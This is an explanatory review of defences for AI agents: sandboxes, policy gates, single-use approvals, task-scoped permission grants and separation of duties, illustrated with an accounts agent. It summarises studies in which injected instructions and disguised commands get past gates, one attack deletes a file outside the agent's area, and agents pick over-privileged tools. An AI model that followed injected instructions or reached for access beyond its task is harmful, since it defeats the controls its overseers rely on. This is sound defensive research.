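| List of allowed tools and commands | 66 | 46 | 7 |
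| The same list, with a sandbox for commands | 56 | 46 | 7 |
| ZTAC's broker, without a sandbox around the agent | 12 | 43 | 4 |
| Full ZTAC | 2 | 43 | 4 |

The sandbox around the agent prevented ten attacks that would otherwise have bypassed the broker. The two attacks that still succeeded sent secret data to an address the policy allowed, which ZTAC isn't designed to prevent in general.

Full ZTAC blocked 58 attacks outright and held 14 for review, which would be harmless only if the reviewer refused them. When Commey removed the approval requirement, 18 more attacks succeeded, the largest increase from removing any single part of the broker's protection. ZTAC required approval 8 times during the 46 ordinary operations, but the simulated reviewer always agreed, so the test didn't measure how well people would judge the requests.

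The delay was small, at about 4 milliseconds for a minimal request and up to 18 milliseconds extra for the programs tested. More seriously, three of the seven workflows failed, including one that built software by starting another program, as many development tools do.

Commey's evidence comes from one small Python project, without an off-the-shelf agent. While building the tests and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC, seven of which involved confusing a name with an object. ZTAC also reduces the closed-list problem without eliminating it, because it still needs a list of files that other programs might later run, and somebody has to update that list as new tools appear.

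### Separating the planner from the executor

Jing tested a broader design that divides an agent's work among four roles:

- A planner proposes actions.
- A policy gate allows each action, refuses it or asks for approval.
- An executor runs only what the gate has cleared, after checking the approval again.
- An auditor periodically reviews the records.

The agent can't change the gate or the records. The gate applies fixed rules, so persuasion can't change its decisions. This design separates proposing an action from deciding on it, but it doesn't add a second party with independent evidence about whether an invoice is genuine.

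The planner can submit either an ordinary command or a typed request. A typed request has an operation from a fixed list, full file paths, and arguments of specified kinds. The gate can read these fields without interpreting a command.

Jing wrote 313 test cases. They included 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations and 122 disguised ones, along with cases that tampered with approvals or introduced faults. The study compared eight versions of the system. Attack success in this table is based on the disguised operations that could actually run, of which there were 117 for every version shown except the one limited to typed requests:

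| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks denied |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that matches the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Typed requests only | 22.2% | 0% |
| Full policy layer | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full policy layer and operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The result for typed requests isn't comparable with the others, because that version doesn't accept ordinary commands and only 18 attacks applied to it. With so few attacks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 45%. The full policy layer accepts both kinds of request, so it still has to deal with disguised commands.

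The last two rows give the clearest comparison because they differ only in the sandbox. The sandbox reduced attack success by 23 percentage points, but it also caused all the denials of ordinary tasks. Some of these denials may be avoidable, because the gate allowed work in a temporary folder that the sandbox didn't let the agent change. Matching the two boundaries should reduce unnecessary denials.

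Jing's three models with only a written instruction to seek approval provide a baseline. These figures use the majority decision from the five attempts at each case:

| Model with instructions only | Disguised operations permitted | Ordinary tasks not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.8% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.9% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 0% |

The models interfered less with ordinary work than the gate did, but they stopped very few attacks. Their answers were also inconsistent, with all five attempts agreeing in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The comparison with the gate is approximate because the models received a smaller sample of cases.

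In all these results, Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming that an agent might approve its own request. This is a sensible worst case, but it makes both the models and the gate look less safe than they would be with a careful human reviewer.

The 7.7% figure is also weak because Jing calculated it from a model of how the sandbox should behave. When Jing ran attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that could be evaluated (7.6%) worked. The close match is misleading, because none of the five attacks the model predicted would work did. In one of the attacks that worked, the agent deleted a file outside its permitted area.

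A direct comparison gives better evidence that the sandbox helps. Jing ran 88 attacks with the sandbox on and off; 45 were refused only when it was on, and none were refused only when it was off. The study used one Windows computer, so other systems may give different results.

Jing's log also lost 9.7% of entries when two processes wrote to it at once, and 31.3% when eight did. Under a history-based rule, a lost entry could restore an agent's permission to pay an invoice that it had entered. Locking the log during each write prevented the losses in later tests, although each write took about 4.5 times as long.

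### Approvals that work once

An approval is only useful if the agent then does what the reviewer approved. Jing's first version checked whether the request had changed, but not whether the file to be run had changed. In a live test of seven ways to alter an approved action, two of them deleted a decoy file.

Jing fixed this by recording a fingerprint of the file's contents when the gate makes its decision. The executor calculates the fingerprint again before running the file and refuses to run it if the fingerprint has changed. This second check raised the share of tampering attempts blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. Jing also made each approval valid for only one use, which the executor records. This raised the share of reuse attempts blocked from 77.8% to 100%.

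Each of Commey's approvals can also be used only once. It applies only to the agent that made the request, with the same arguments and the same underlying object, and it expires after ten minutes.

The accounts department could do the same for payments. Suppose Priya approves a payment of £400 to a supplier for invoice 4711. The approval should fail if anyone changes the amount or the supplier's bank details, or if the agent tries to use it again. If the payment times out, the agent should check whether the money went through before requesting the new approval that a retry would need. These checks would not stop the payment if Priya approved a fraudulent invoice.

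### What protection costs in lost work

The three main remedies have different strengths:

| Remedy | Where it helps most | What it leaves open | Cost to ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed requests from a closed vocabulary | Routine tasks with a few known steps | Any other tool that can produce the same effect | The agent can't do anything the vocabulary leaves out |
| Effect descriptions | Several tools with one effect | Programs with unpredictable effects, and tools that change without an update to the description | Mistakes can block valid calls, and people must maintain the descriptions |
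| Confinement below the tool layer | General tools such as `run_code` | Harm through files and addresses that the agent is allowed to use | Some legitimate programs stop working |

Typed requests work well for invoices because the operations are few and the fields are known. The company could handle most of the agent's work this way without losing much flexibility. Typed requests would be a poor replacement for a shell in software development, where the next useful command is hard to predict.

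Effect descriptions let the agent keep more of its tools, but each description may contain a mistake. They are probably most worthwhile for actions such as payments, where a few tools lead to one important effect. Confinement is a better backstop for everything else because it doesn't depend on predicting what a program will try to do.

The accounts agent's `run_code` could work on a copy of the spreadsheet, on a machine with no network access and no payment password. The agent could still reconcile accounts, but it would need help with any job that required live data. The payment service should also check who entered each invoice, so that the rule applies however a request arrives. Each party would need its own credential for this, because a shared password would hide who was paying.

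A confined program could still put a wrong total in the spreadsheet. If Priya relied on that total when approving a payment, the error would reach the payment system through a permitted route. Commey describes a similar limit for coding agents, whose changes may run when a developer next builds the software, and concludes that only reviewing the changes can catch the problem.

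## Can roles be drawn up for each task instead of fixed in advance?

An accounts clerk does much the same work every week, so an administrator can set up her role once and leave it alone for years. An accounts agent's work varies more: it might reconcile a spreadsheet in one run, chase a late supplier in the next, and find halfway through a third that it needs a record nobody had mentioned. A fixed role catalogue has to cover all of these needs in advance.

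### Roles that are too broad or too numerous

The company could give the agent one Accounts role containing all six tools, but a run that only needed to add up a spreadsheet could also release money. Narrower roles help until a task needs more than one. Answering a supplier's email requires both the Invoice Clerk and Correspondent roles, which together let the agent pass confidential messages to an outsider.

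If the company instead wrote a role for each kind of task, it would soon have too many roles to manage. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) used a language model to write 600 work requests for six departments of an invented software company. Each request typically needs two to four of 15 permissions, which allows 1,925 combinations even if roles don't distinguish between individual suppliers or invoices. For rules about individual invoices, Mossakowski and colleagues had already proved that a catalogue with fewer roles than permissions cannot work.

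Even broad roles are hard to get right in advance. Noyan set the maximum permissions for each department by reading the company's policy. The generated requests went beyond those limits 46 times, often for ordinary reasons. For example, engineers received email from outside but had no permission to read it. Noyan widened some limits, clarified the policy and generated the requests again, which left three violations. Part of that improvement came from steering the new requests towards the approved procedures, so it doesn't show that the revised limits would suit a real company.

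Some limits can't be written in advance. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer a quarter of her balance to another bank. The correct amount depends on the balance when the agent looks it up. OAuth, the usual standard for giving software limited access to an account, grants access in fixed categories called scopes, and no scope can express a quarter of the current balance.

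### A ceiling with a smaller grant inside it

The company can keep its roles and use them as ceilings. A ceiling C is the most an agent may ever receive, and each task gets a smaller grant G inside it:

G ⊆ C

A mistake in the grant can then stall a task or give the agent more access than the task needs, but it can't give the agent permissions beyond the ceiling. A task grant can also be narrower than an RBAC session, because it can include a single permission from a role without the rest.

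Noyan's design gives the agent a permission only if three separate sources allow it:

- **Role ceiling:** A fixed table lists the most that each department's agents may have.
- **Task classifier:** A separate model reads the user's request and predicts which permissions it needs. It must be more confident to grant a risky permission, such as sending external email, than to grant access to the company wiki.
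- **Forbidden combinations:** Fixed rules break up dangerous sets. If the first two sources would allow both database access and external email, the third removes the email permission.

The agent is not allowed to influence the classifier's prediction, because a compromised agent would invent reasons to get more permissions. An attacker who could alter the user's request might still mislead the classifier, but could not get permissions beyond the ceiling or in a forbidden combination.

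Suppose Priya asks the accounts agent to enter the invoices from the mailbox and tell the suppliers that their invoices have arrived. The ceiling contains all six tools, and the classifier correctly picks `read_inbox`, `enter_invoice` and `send_email`. If the company forbids reading the inbox and sending email together, the third source removes `send_email`. The agent can enter the invoices, but someone else must write to the suppliers.

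Noyan has not yet trained the classifier, so nobody has measured how many attacks the design stops or how many tasks it lets agents finish. The existing results are about the labels meant for training the classifier. On 60 requests, a language model chose exactly the same permissions as a human expert 68% of the time, or 85% after the expert reviewed their disagreements. The expert was judging disagreements with their own labels, so the 85% may be too high.

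A more basic difficulty is that the classifier works from the opening request. In Noyan's example, an agent investigating a software failure reads a ticket, which leads it to the code, and it then has to run the code to reproduce the bug. If the grant covers only the ticket, the agent cannot go on to the code. A grant that covers every later step may be almost as large as the ceiling.

Predicting permissions early can keep planted instructions from influencing them. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent whose software sets a ceiling on permissions for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available, so instructions planted in the repository can't change it. Sub-agents later receive narrower grants within that ceiling. Something similar could work for the accounts agent if its grant could grow during the task, but the design would have to specify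 who may enlarge it.

### Who may widen a grant?

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, leave the decision to the user. The agent starts with no permissions and submits a plan listing the calls it expects to make. A solver then looks for the cheapest set of OAuth scopes that covers every call:

minimise ∑ cost(v) · x(v)

Here x(v) is 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of operations the scope allows. If the plan needs permissions the agent doesn't already have, the user can allow them once, for the session or permanently.

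In one example, a user asks an agent to reply to an email about a film night, but the email contains an injected instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan and MiniScope requests full access to Gmail, so the user has a chance to notice the problem. MiniScope can't help if the injected instruction needs only permissions the agent already has.

The set of scopes that permits the fewest operations is also not always the safest. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that a task may have several minimal permissions, none of which contains another. For example, an agent could read one supplier's March invoice with access to either all of that supplier's invoices or every supplier's invoices for March. MiniScope would choose by counting operations, which treats deleting a message as no worse than reading one. Developers can substitute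 another measure, but someone has to decide how much weight to give each operation.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write the grant as a list of permitted calls, including limits on their arguments. The model proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver compares each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P and applies it automatically only if:

Allowed(P′) ⊆ Allowed(P)

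Suppose the agent reads a to-do list that includes posting a summary on Slack. Adding the Slack tool expands the agent's permissions, so it needs approval. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, restricting messages to that name narrows the permissions, so it takes effect at once. A planted email may trick the model into proposing a new permission, but the solver will still classify the proposal as an expansion. The company can have a person review expansions, or set the system to accept or reject them all.

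*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives more of the decision to language models. A planner lists the expected calls and their arguments before the agent reads any outside material. If the agent later departs from the plan, read-only calls go ahead automatically. For each call that changes data or contacts someone, a second model judges whether it fits the user's request. If it judges that a call doesn't fit, the user decides whether to allow it. Another component removes from tool results any instructions that conflict with the request.

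| System | What produces the grant | Who may widen it | Attack success without and with the system | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-source design | Role table, classifier and forbidden combinations | Nobody during the task | Not tested | Not tested |
| MiniScope | Solver, from the agent's plan | The user | Not tested | Not tested |
| Progent | Language model, from the request and later results | A person or a chosen setting | 39.9% and 1.0% | Little change |
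| DRIFT | Language model, from the request | A second model or the user; reads are automatic | 30.7% and 1.4% | 63.6% and 57.3% |

Both sets of attack figures come from AgentDojo, but Progent's agent used GPT-4o and DRIFT's used the smaller GPT-4o mini, so the figures don't show which system is better. Both models are now old.

Progent's 1.0% comes from the setting that accepts every expansion. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to represent a careless user, but it also meant that the solver's guarantee added no protection, so the protection came from the policies the model wrote. The figure was 2.5% when the first policy was frozen, and zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of the proposed updates were expansions, few enough for a person to review properly.

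DRIFT's tests give the clearest measure of what a fixed grant costs:

| Version of the agent | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan that a second model may widen | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| The same, with conflicting instructions removed | 57.3% | 1.4% |

Letting a model widen the plan recovered most of the lost tasks, but attacks succeeded more than twice as often until the last component removed the planted instructions. The fixed plan did about as well as the flexible one on tasks with one or two calls and much worse on longer ones. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, every defence that Li, Liu and colleagues tested performed poorly. CaMeL, which also makes its whole plan before reading anything, completed none of the tasks.

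DRIFT's automatic approval of reads would also be a poor choice for the accounts agent, because it would cover `read_inbox`.

Zhu and colleagues compared MiniScope's solver with five language models that chose scopes for the same plans. On average, the models' choices allowed between 3% and 119% more operations than the solver's, depending on the model and the kind of task. The solver was bound to do better, since it minimises the number of operations allowed. More tellingly, the solver found that ChatGPT's Gmail connector had requested access to 50 operations when scopes covering 32 would have supported its advertised tools. MiniScope added only 1% to 6% to running time, but simulated users had to confirm 18% to 60% of requests, and a real person would soon pay less attention to so many prompts.

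### Choosing a plan that needs less

A solver can find the smallest set of permissions for a plan and still give the agent more than the task needs, because the plan itself may use a more powerful tool than necessary. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang and colleagues) measured how often agents choose such tools. Each of its 544 scenarios offered three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could do the job. The ordinary tools sometimes returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection.

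GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios. In 13 more, it switched to a powerful tool after trying one ordinary tool, and in another 35 it switched after trying two, although a third was still available. An agent that plans again after each failure would therefore tend to ask for more access as the task went on, and a patient user might see each request as reasonable.

Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably stop them from using powerful tools unnecessarily. It reduced one small Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of unnecessary use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at unnecessary use worked better, lowering the rate for another Qwen model from 64.9% to 27.0%.

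A simpler remedy is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reran the scenarios on eight models and found that this information cut unnecessary use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. On most models, it mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until all the ordinary ones had failed. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege helped more. In the best configuration, agents completed 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%.

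Wei and Xiong recommend comparing plans by the authority they need before working out permissions for any one of them. Zhou and Zhang state the condition formally. For a goal g, the agent should look for a plan π such that:

π ∈ Π_q(g) and A(π) ⊆ G

Π_q(g) is the set of plans that reach the goal with at least quality q, A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π needs, and G is the current grant.

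Suppose Priya asks the accounts agent to find at least 95% of the errors in March's invoice spreadsheet. The grant lets it read that spreadsheet and run programs on a machine with no network access. It considers two plans:

| Plan | Errors it should find | Permissions it needs | Within the grant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the spreadsheet with a program | 96% | Read the spreadsheet; run code offline | Yes |
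| Email the spreadsheet to an outside auditor | 99% | Read the spreadsheet; email the auditor | No |

Both plans are good enough, but only the first satisfies the condition, so the agent can start without asking for anything. If Priya wanted 98%, the first plan would no longer be good enough, and no remaining plan would fit the grant. The agent could then ask for permission to send this spreadsheet to this auditor, or ask Priya whether 96% is enough.

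The agent may not know enough at the start to compare plans. Zhou and Zhang suggest first granting limited access for exploration, then treating any larger grant as a separate request. In Noyan's example, the agent could use the first grant to read the ticket and the code, then ask to run the code once it knew why it needed to.

The condition doesn't separate duties, however. If G contains permission both to enter and to authorise, a plan to enter an invoice and then pay it satisfies the condition.

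### Do generated roles still separate duties?

Suppose software creates these three roles while the agent works through a backlog, and the company wants to ensure that nobody can perform all three steps alone:

| Generated role | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Intake | Enter, verify |
| Payment | Authorise |
| Disputes | Verify, authorise |

The company makes Intake and Payment mutually exclusive, which looks sufficient until someone notices that an agent can hold Intake and Disputes. Making that pair exclusive too solves the problem. Five of the eight possible combinations of roles remain, counting the empty one, and none includes both entering and authorising. (The stricter rule against performing any two steps would rule out Intake by itself.)

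Software can easily confirm that nobody holds two exclusive roles, but it is much harder to confirm that the exclusions achieve their purpose. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri prove that this second problem is coNP-complete, even in a basic form. A counterexample is easy to recognise, but researchers believe that no method can quickly rule out counterexamples in every case.

Pairs of exclusive roles are enough to make the problem this hard. Take a logic puzzle whose variables can each be true or false, with clauses such as "x is true or y is false". The puzzle can be turned into roles as follows:

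1. For each variable, create one role for "true" and one for "false", and make the two exclusive.
2. For each clause, create one permission.
3. Give each role the permissions for the clauses that its setting would satisfy.

A user can collect every permission without breaking an exclusion exactly when some choice of settings satisfies every clause. Deciding whether such a choice exists is a standard NP-complete problem, so a fast way to check the roles would also solve that problem quickly.

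An accounts department's version of the problem is far easier because its sensitive tasks have few steps. A user never needs more than three roles to collect three permissions. With 100 roles, a computer can quickly check all 166,750 combinations of one, two or three. For larger cases, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri show how to translate the problem for existing satisfiability solvers, which often work well in practice. They also warn that exclusions may stop working when the permissions inside a role change, so software that generates roles would have to repeat the check every time.

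Passing the check isn't enough if grants change between steps. On Monday the agent could receive permission to enter invoice 4711, and on Tuesday permission to authorise its payment, just as Bob could pay for his own order once his permissions had changed. Noyan's third source would examine each grant separately and find no forbidden combination. Progent would classify a swap within one task as an expansion, but to spot the conflict, the approver would have to know what the agent had already done.

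It is safest to keep the separation rule out of the generated roles. A permanent record would show who had acted on each invoice, and the monitor would allow a call only if the generated role included it and the record did not rule it out. A badly generated role could then give the agent too many tools, but it couldn't let the agent pay an invoice it had entered, as long as the record also covered tools with hidden effects.

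### When agents can change the rules

Some designs would go further and let agents create other agents, pass permissions to them, or write new rules for passing permissions. The company would then want to know whether any sequence of these changes could give the wrong agent permission to release money.

In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman modeled permissions as a table with a row for each party, a column for each object, and a set of rights in each cell. A command can add or remove rights, or create or destroy parties and objects, if certain rights are already present. A right leaks if a command can add it to a cell that didn't contain it. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every set of commands and every starting table, whether a given right could ever leak.

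The proof uses the table to simulate a computer. A chain of parties serves as the memory, and the rights in the table represent the stored symbols and the computer's current state. Each step of a program becomes a command, and creating a new party adds memory. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman arranged the commands so that a particular right leaks exactly when the program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, so none can decide in every case whether the right leaks.

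The result rules out a single method for all systems, but many particular systems are easy to analyse. The 1976 paper identifies two restrictions that make the question decidable:

- **No command may create parties or objects.** The table then has a limited number of possible states, and a computer can in principle examine them all, though this may take far too long.
- **Each command may perform only one basic operation.** A command can't, for example, create an agent and give it a permission in the same step.

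Forbidding commands to remove or destroy anything doesn't make the general question decidable, as Harrison and Ruzzo proved in 1978.

Neither restriction suits agents that routinely start sub-agents and give them permissions. A ceiling on permissions is a simpler solution. Under Muruaga's delegation rule, no chain of delegations can produce a permission that the first agent lacked. If people may approve larger grants, the company can assume the worst case, in which they approve everything up to the ceiling. As long as no agent can change the ceiling, the company then only has to check whether it includes `authorise_payment` to find out whether the agent or its sub-agents could ever obtain that permission.
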